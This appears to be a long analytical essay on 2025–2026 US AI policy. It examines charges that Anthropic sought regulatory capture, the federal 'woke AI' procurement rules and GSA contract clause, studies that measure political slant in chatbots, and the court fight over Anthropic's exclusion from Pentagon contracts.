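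| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million bill as share of revenue | $10 million bill as share of revenue | SB 53's full duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $5 million | 20% | 200% | Exempt |
| Mid-sized firm | $500 million | 0.2% | 2% | Apply just above this level |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | $7 billion | 0.014% | 0.14% | Apply |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $65 billion | 0.0015% | 0.015% | Apply |

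Without an exemption, the critics would be right. The same compliance cost would take a share of revenue 13,000 times larger from the startup than from Anthropic in 2026, and even the smaller cost would take a fifth of the startup's revenue. SB 53 removes nearly all of that burden. A company with $5 million in revenue could reach 10^26 operations only if investors paid for the computing, and it would then owe the lighter duties. So Amodei slightly overstates the exemption when he says that the law completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold.

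The remaining disadvantage falls on firms whose revenue has just passed $500 million. Compliance still costs them 130 times the share of revenue that it costs Anthropic, but 0.2 per cent of revenue, or even 2 per cent, is unlikely to decide whether a company survives. SB 53 therefore does not meet the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, at least for startups.

Anthropic may gain something from SB 53 at the expense of its large rivals. When it endorsed the bill, it argued that without such a law, developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a mandatory rule would create "a level playing field". Anthropic already published its safety protocol, so a law requiring publication cost it little and prevented OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI from saving money by disclosing less. Anthropic stated this commercial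 interest openly, and it coincides with the public interest in knowing what these companies do, a combination Yandle described. But Sacks's complaint concerned startups, and the companies the law constrains are among the richest in the world.

Anthropic's proposals have varied in how many firms they would cover. In July 2025 it suggested a federal threshold of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). SB 53, which the company later praised for protecting startups, sets its revenue threshold at $500 million, so Anthropic's first proposal would have covered smaller firms. A later federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws, also uses the $500 million threshold, Roll Call reports.

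### From disclosure to approval

The case for the charge became stronger in June 2026. Amodei argued in his essay that transparency had been right when the risks were vague, and that "more serious and binding regulation" should follow now that they were clear. He proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could then block or reverse a release. He asked for protections against political favouritism and promised "substantial financial backing" for the legislation, on top of Anthropic's campaign spending.

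Amodei went further in a new essay on 30 November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes the essay's five legislative principles. They include risk assessments before a company trains a model, government power to stop training as well as release, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Requiring companies to get permission to sell comes much closer to what Stigler had in mind than requiring them to publish a document. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. Waiting for approval burdens a company more than the paperwork does, and a startup that lives on investors' money can't wait as long as a firm with $65 billion coming in. The rules may also be vague enough that a large firm's lawyers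 and contacts help decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

The thresholds again weaken the charge. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. The spending criterion would include a heavily funded newcomer with almost no sales, whereas SB 53's full duties would not apply to it. For such a company, a $10 million compliance bill is at most 1 per cent of its research budget, so expense alone would not keep it out, though delay might.

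Amodei has a better argument against the charge than the exemptions. In a post on X on 15 August, he wrote that the testing he favours is stricter for the most advanced models than for those behind them, which "differentially advantages challengers". A rule that slows the leader and leaves the followers alone shrinks the leader's advantage, which is not what one would expect from a captured regulator. Amodei made a similar claim about slowing AI development, saying that it should constrain the very best models and not those catching up.

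This holds as long as the challengers stay behind. Such a rule helps competitors catch up with the leaders but makes it harder to pass them, because a company that catches up faces the same tests and has to slow down just when it might overtake Anthropic. How much that matters depends on details such as how long the tests take and who decides where the frontier lies, and lobbyists would fight over those details.

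Critics also ask why Amodei prefers this kind of rule. The Townhall article notes that his September essay on pacing did not discuss product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its products cause. An audit costs a large firm relatively little, whereas liability grows with sales, so a self-interested market leader has reason to prefer audits. The question is a good one for Anthropic, but one essay's omission is weak evidence that the company wants to avoid liability. Also, a court can award damages only after a catastrophe, which is late if the danger is a pandemic.

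### Open-weight models and friendly experts

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download, modify and run. Such models compete with Claude on price, and many of the best come from China. Sacks's allies often say Anthropic wants to suppress them. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when reports said US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised a letter against broad restrictions, and more than two dozen companies signed it, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Sacks said the industry should watch Anthropic "like a hawk".

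In *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He instead wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of others at industrial scale, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He refused to sign the letter because he rejected its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to build and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, attackers could turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence might take years.

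The claim that Anthropic sought to outlaw its Chinese competitors is inaccurate, but each measure on Amodei's list would help Anthropic's business. Chip controls slow Chinese developers, and limits on copying protect the value of Claude's answers. Compulsory testing would burden open-weight developers more than others, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Amodei's opponents also had commercial interests. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* points out that Huang wants to sell chips to China and that Mark Zuckerberg, who warned of "regulatory capture", was protecting Meta's own open-weight models.

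The critics' most specific evidence concerns who would do the testing. A leading candidate is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Other critics stress that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, early investors in Anthropic, also fund groups that campaign on AI safety.

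Anyone designing a regulator should take these ties seriously, because evaluators who share friends, funders and assumptions with one company may go easy on it even if no one tells them to. But the ties don't show that donors created the safety movement to enrich Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety research in 2016, five years before the company existed. People who feared AI became donors, researchers and investors in a small field, which explains both their sincerity and their conflicts of interest.

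### The August 2026 debate on a regulator

The argument over a new regulator began on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reports that Baker saw this as reflecting a vision in which only Anthropic and the government decide who gets powerful AI. Baker also asked Amodei to be a more positive advocate for his industry, arguing that public hostility to AI could cause America to lose its lead.

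Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's communications chief, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, also disputed it, and Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight". Baker added that many serious people in Silicon Valley believed some version of it because it matched Amodei's public messaging. If the story seems plausible because of what people already think of Amodei, it can't also count as evidence for that opinion.

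Amodei's post of 15 August replied to the larger argument but did not address the quotation, as Sacks quickly pointed out. Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley treats regulation, capture and the concentration of power as one thing, while people outside "this bubble" often see regulation as a limit on companies. He thought both views were too simple. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, and gave the example of courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He attributed the concentration of power in AI to the cost of computing, since larger training runs produce better models. Open-weight models, in his view, only move some of that power to whoever owns the most chips.

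Amodei also denied that his warnings had turned the public against AI. He said people already suspected that companies and governments were "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that advertisements about curing cancer would not persuade them otherwise (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He said the fairest criticism of Anthropic was that it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised.

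In the same post, Amodei supported an idea from Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for, and it writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Amodei also said he was very supportive of the pre-release testing that the Trump administration was reportedly planning.

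Sacks, by then no longer the White House AI czar, rejected the proposal the same month. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his remarks with approval. He said that calling the body self-regulating was "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences. He noted that the FDA and the FAA take years to approve new products, and predicted that models would wait in line and that China, which would accept no such constraint, would win.

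Amodei has conceded part of this. In his June essay he complained that drug candidates typically need seven to eight years to pass through regulation, and he warned that AI-designed medicines would overload the system. He wants faster approval for the products of AI and slower release for AI itself, because he thinks the technology is more dangerous than its products. This position is consistent, but it leaves open how to build an AI regulator that works faster than the FDA.

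The complaint about the queue is also separate from the charge of capture. If every leading developer has to wait, Anthropic waits too, and the public may lose some benefits while nobody in the industry gains. Under capture theory, the worry about a body like FINRA is that it might be too close to the firms it regulates, because they would pay for it and supply much of its expertise. Sacks objected that the proposed body would be an arm of the state. If he is right, the danger of capture depends on who staffs and advises it, and his remark about METR is more relevant than his joke about the DMV.

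Kahn replied to Sacks with the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that large chains probably find compliance easier, but argued that the public is better off with the rules. He added that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison suits SB 53 better than Amodei's newer plans, because restaurants don't need an inspector to approve each dish before they serve it.

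### Evidence about motive

The final step of the charge, which concerns motive, is the hardest to prove. Sacks has sometimes made the charge more carefully. On his podcast in May 2025 he said that loss of control and widespread unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was exaggerating them beyond the evidence and had "an agenda". Exaggeration is easier to establish than motive, but it would not show that the warnings were insincere, since people also exaggerate dangers they sincerely fear.

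Anthropic's defenders often point to the harm its positions have done it. By the summer of 2026 officials had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of its models, and a speaker at a congressional hearing in April had called Amodei "an ideological lunatic", according to Fortune (2026). Yet the company kept growing, with revenue rising about ninefold between October 2025 and August 2026, and it went public in the autumn at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. The harm also does not prove that its motives were good, because a self-serving strategy can backfire. Anthropic widened its demands after the penalties began, which is stronger evidence. A company that issued warnings only to win favourable rules might have become quieter once the government started to punish it.

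People with no frontier model to sell have given the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and another founder of the field, signed the extinction statement that year alongside the chief executives. Their warnings are strong evidence against the idea that companies invented catastrophic risk as a sales pitch. They do less to clear Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, because Yandle's theory predicts that sincere campaigners will appear alongside the people who profit.

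Sacks accuses Anthropic of acting in its own interests, and his own interests have also drawn scrutiny. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments while serving in the White House, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI, which his policies could help. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules for part-time officials, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which AI holdings he should sell, and that government service had cost him money. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said his side had disproved its accusations before publication.

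A person with investments in AI start-ups would have reason to oppose rules that burden start-ups. Such investments don't show that Sacks's views are insincere, since he spent much of his career backing such companies and may believe what he learned there. Amodei asks for the same benefit of the doubt, and neither man's finances can establish whether a particular rule is worth having.

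## "Woke AI" as an accusation and as a federal purchasing rule

Unlike the charge of regulatory capture, the charge of being "woke" carried a penalty of its own, at least on paper. By the time Sacks used "Woke AI" against Anthropic in October 2025, Trump had already made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to the government. But that rule covers the answers a model gives, and most of the complaints behind Anthropic's label are about other things.

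### The July 2025 order

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* opens with a finding that ideological bias can distort what AI produces. Its main target is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines broadly enough to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating who appears in images, and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It gives three examples without naming companies. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for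 other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is recognisably Google's Gemini, which stopped generating images of people for some months in 2024 after an outcry. The finding does not mention Anthropic or catastrophic risk, and it uses the phrase "existential threat" to describe the danger it says DEI poses to reliable AI.

Agencies may buy only language models developed under two principles:

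- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

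The neutrality principle is narrower than the order's title suggests. It forbids only hidden slant, and a supplier can comply by disclosing its evaluations or its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The word "intentionally" also seems to exempt any bias that a model picks up by accident from its training text, which is probably where much of the slant comes from.

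The order applies only to models that federal agencies buy. It told the budget office to write detailed guidance, with exceptions as appropriate for national security systems. After that, agencies had to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. A supplier that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the fault. If the agency then ends the contract, the supplier pays the cost of taking the system out of service. The order contains no fine or ban on future sales.

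### The budget office's guidance

Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance on 11 December, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) implements the principles mostly through documentation requirements. Any agency buying a language model must ask the supplier for its acceptable use policy, a system card or similar summary of the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For more sensitive uses, the agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias test results, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules.

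An acceptable use policy lists what a developer forbids customers to do with its model. In December 2025 the budget office treated such limits as an ordinary part of a sale, but two months later Anthropic lost the government's business because of its limits.

Vought also strengthened the order's penalty. He told agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they could end a contract for default if a supplier refused to correct a fault. A contractor that knowingly makes false statements about a material requirement can face triple damages under the False Claims Act, so a false promise of neutrality could cost it much more than the contract is worth.

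Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. It does not bind national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair, but the obvious alternative to self-evaluation is an official test of political neutrality, and the results would depend heavily on which officials wrote it.

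### From the draft clause to the contract

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to write such a test into its contracts. Its first draft clause, in March 2026, let the government run its own benchmarks on a supplier's system at any time without having to reveal them. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, asked the agency to describe the benchmarks when it signs a contract and not to change the description afterwards.

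Companies that resell other firms' models made the more basic objection that they do not control those models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a contractors' coalition whose members therefore "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality." Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

GSA made concessions twice. The table compares the March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the June draft, as described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the final clause, as reported in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

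| | March draft | June draft | Clause issued in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that developers follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as" DEI | Same, without naming DEI | Ban mostly gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
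| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the fault | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA issued the clause on 28 September (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026), and it has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October (MeriTalk, *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and will handle government data.

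Most of the neutrality principle had disappeared by then. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She thought the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a supplier over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less opportunity than under the drafts.

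The suspension row supports their caution. GSA now asks suppliers to promise less, but it also lets the government do more without giving a reason. An open-ended suspension could hurt a company with a large federal contract more than a capped bill for removal.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was adding neutrality language to its AI procurements. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October its contracting chief, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. He gave them three templates, one for choosing what a supplier must disclose, one for solicitations and one for contracts. Offices may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

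No supplier appears to have lost a contract for breaching either principle. The nearest case is GSA's decision in early 2026 to end the OneGov agreement under which Anthropic had offered Claude across the government for $1. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reported the termination as part of the Pentagon's dispute with the company over restrictions on the use of Claude, not as a response to slanted answers. GSA's first neutrality clause was still a draft open for comment at the time.

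Such a rule can also have effects that a list of cancelled contracts would not show. A developer might adjust its model in advance, or a small firm might decide not to bid.

### How the word reached Anthropic

This is partly because Biden's 2023 order on AI put safety testing and civil rights in the same document. Brookings notes that Biden warned of AI that had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", and that Trump described this focus on equity as "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology". People who disliked the order as a whole could easily treat safety and equity as one programme and suspect anyone who had worked on the order of believing in both.

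Some of those people went to Anthropic, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology policy at the National Security Council. Their government work concerned model testing and competition with China, not the race or sex of people in generated images. Hiring them is reasonable evidence that Anthropic was comfortable with Biden's AI policy, but little evidence of how Claude answers questions on immigration.

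Amodei's "feudal warlord" remark and his endorsement of Harris are separate from his warnings about the dangers of AI, which a chief executive who had endorsed Trump could also make.

Effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good, is the only one of these links that involves catastrophic risk. Many of its followers have concluded that preventing an AI disaster is among the best uses of money and careers, and several of Anthropic's founders, staff and early investors have ties to it. Krishnan had described it as an ally of the left. This is partly right, since surveys find far more of the movement's members on the left than on the right. But its typical concerns, such as malaria nets, farm animals and human extinction, fall well outside the definition of DEI in Trump's order, and some progressives dislike the movement because they think it neglects bias and other present harms.

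Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then changed what the word meant. In a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas in January 2026, he promised that the department's AI would "not be woke" and would operate without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The July order had used "woke" for models that give slanted answers, but Hegseth used it for models whose suppliers limit what the military may do with them. Claude could therefore give politically neutral answers and still fail his test. When Trump told agencies to stop using Claude in February, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the name of effective altruism.

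The administration can defend this wider meaning. A private company's refusal to allow a lawful operation rests on a moral judgment, and elected officials can reasonably object when a supplier's morals override their own. But that objection is about contract terms. Of the four triggers, warnings have the weakest connection with the label, and they are connected to it only through a movement that shares Anthropic's fears.

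### Measuring the slant

None of this answers the original question of whether Claude's politics show in its answers. Three sets of results from 2025 bear on it.

David Rozado's January study for the Manhattan Institute used four measures, because earlier work had relied heavily on political quizzes that chatbots seldom face in ordinary use. He compared the models' vocabulary with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, assessed the politics of their policy recommendations, measured how warmly they wrote about public figures from each side, and gave them the quizzes. Most models leaned left, to varying degrees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's main model, leaned less than most of its major rivals. Critics can't easily dismiss this result as favoritism, since it came from a conservative think tank. However, any overall ranking depends on how much each measure counts, and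 using vocabulary similar to that of Democratic members of Congress doesn't make a model's answers wrong.

In May, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions, collecting some 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, roughly four times that of Google's. Musk's xAI, which advertises its models as free of political correctness, came second, so an owner's politics are evidently a poor guide to how people perceive the product. However, the study measured only perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one party on that question.

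Anthropic published its own test in November, a few weeks after the exchange with Sacks. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democratic approach to health care and one in favour of the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and committed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested had refused.

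| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the judge, which could have biased the results in its favour. But it published the method so that others could repeat it, reported broadly similar results with GPT-5 as the grader, and ranked two rivals above itself, which a company rigging the test would probably have avoided. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The test's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. It covered only American politics and single exchanges, and it measured equal treatment of partisan requests. A model could score perfectly and still give a politically slanted answer to a plain factual question, which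 is the behaviour Trump's order describes.

Together, the studies give the administration decent grounds for saying that language models lean left, but almost none for singling out Anthropic. They are also dated, because developers have since replaced the models they tested. GSA has the right to test the models it buys, and its results could provide newer evidence from outside the industry if the agency publishes them.

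### Conditions on a supplier's speech

The government's constitutional argument is that, as a customer, it can choose what it buys. On this view, an agency that rejects a slanted research assistant for a neutral one is not censoring the developer, just as it does not censor a publisher by choosing a different textbook. Trump's order relies on this distinction between buying and regulating when it says the government does not wish to regulate models in the private marketplace.

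Critics answer with the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it need not offer. In the leading modern case, from 2013, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups taking federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may set the terms of the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

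With AI, it is hard to decide where the programme ends, because developers generally train one model for everybody and adjust it for particular customers. The order calls for models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which could cover the version the public uses. The later documents are more careful. Vought let suppliers comply largely through disclosure, and GSA's March draft would have tested each system "as deployed and configured for government users". A rule confined to the government's own copy of Claude is much easier to defend than one about how Anthropic trains it.

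Critics also argue that the order itself takes sides, since it names one ideology as a dogma and gives no example from the right. Courts are most suspicious of rules that favor one viewpoint over another. GSA weakened this objection to its own clause when it dropped the reference to DEI in June, but the order still refers to DEI. Another argument relies on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion on social media, which rejected the idea that a state may correct the political balance of a private platform's feed. The opinion helps developers only if a chatbot's answers, or the choices behind them, count as the developers' speech, and the courts have not settled that.

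Vagueness is the critics' most intuitive complaint but probably their weakest in court, because "unsolicited ideological content" is hardly vaguer than a standard the Supreme Court upheld in 1998. That law required the federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The justices accepted that the standard was imprecise but allowed more imprecision when the government spends money than when it punishes people.

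A challenge to the neutrality terms as written would therefore probably fail, and a supplier may struggle to bring one before losing a contract or a bid under them. A challenge to how officials apply the terms could go differently, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. A supplier with evidence that officials ended its contract over its chief executive's politics and cited a few slanted answers as a pretext would have a far stronger case than one objecting to the terms themselves.

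## Exclusion from federal contracts, and two courts' answers on why

In March 2026 Anthropic went to court, arguing that officials had shut it out of government work to punish it for what it said. Two federal courts judged the claim on much the same evidence and disagreed. In August a district judge in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In September a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

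### Two limits and a deadline

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision.

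Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon was not troubled by the limits at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the two-year agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon changed its position in the autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials now wanted an "all lawful uses" term with no exceptions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI makes possible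 a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two restrictions.

On 9 January Hegseth extended the demand to all AI services, instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for them, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The argument was also becoming public. In a January speech at SpaceX's base, Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with *The New York Times* on 12 February.

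The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

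Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values or fail to work safely, and said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the department's terms.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier's morals should not override the decisions of elected officials, and it also had a practical objection. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander would have good reason to dislike this arrangement, even if Anthropic could present it as flexibility.

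### Three measures

At 3:47 on the Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it up to six months. He said the government would never do business with the company again, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own ban, under which no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. Read literally, it covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to both the military and Anthropic. Neither man cited a law authorising his order.

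Hegseth also directed his department to make a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The department made two, both dated 3 March. One relied on section 3252 of the military procurement code, which Congress passed in 2010, fearing that foreign powers would tamper with defence computers. That section covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the government had never before applied its label to an American company. The other relied on section 4713 of the federal contracts code, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

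Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and extended the prohibition to defence contracts.

### The test, and why two courts applied it

Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, and Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. The dispute was over whether the government had gone further than that, and why.

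Retaliation is hard to prove because officials rarely announce it, so courts break the question into steps. The company must show that the Constitution protects its speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it does, the government loses unless it shows that it would have done the same had the company kept quiet. Showing that it lawfully could have done so is not enough.

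Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because of the two designations. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Lawfare explains, so that court took the challenge to the section 4713 designation. Everything else went to Lin, a Biden appointee, who provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and issued a final ruling on them on 27 August without a trial.

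### Judge Lin's ruling

On the first step, government lawyers argued that speech connected with a contract negotiation is not protected. Lin rejected this, citing a 2018 Supreme Court decision that treated a union's bargaining with a state as a matter of great public concern. She reasoned that the limits on military AI concern the public at least as much. The government did not contest the second step, and a government-wide ban backed by a boycott would deter almost any company.

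Lin relied mainly on officials' own words to establish the causal link. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". A four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, was more damaging. In it, he said Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He listed this among the reasons a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become an unacceptable threat to national security.

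The memo also supports the government's account. Michael began his list with contract terms, writing that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond what the law requires. He added its supposed demand for an approval role in operations, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Public criticism was one of Michael's reasons, but the memo doesn't show that he would have recommended anything different without it.

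That is why the government's burden mattered so much. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin found several reasons for doubt:

- The Pentagon had lived with the two limits, and with stricter ones, without calling them a security risk.
- Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel reached the press.
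- The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal.
- On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The email is the hardest item for the government to explain, because an official who believed a company might sabotage American weapons would not be about to sign a new contract with it. Government lawyers argued that the continuing talks showed the dispute was not about speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, that the department could accept Anthropic's private position and was punishing the company for its public one. She also cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential, and later talks between the White House and the company about its new model, Mythos.

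Her reasoning is weaker where she treats a government filing as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation. The filing raised the possibility that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. But on 24 February Hegseth had told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting the terms. He threatened to penalize the company for refusing to sign and did not mention speaking to the press.

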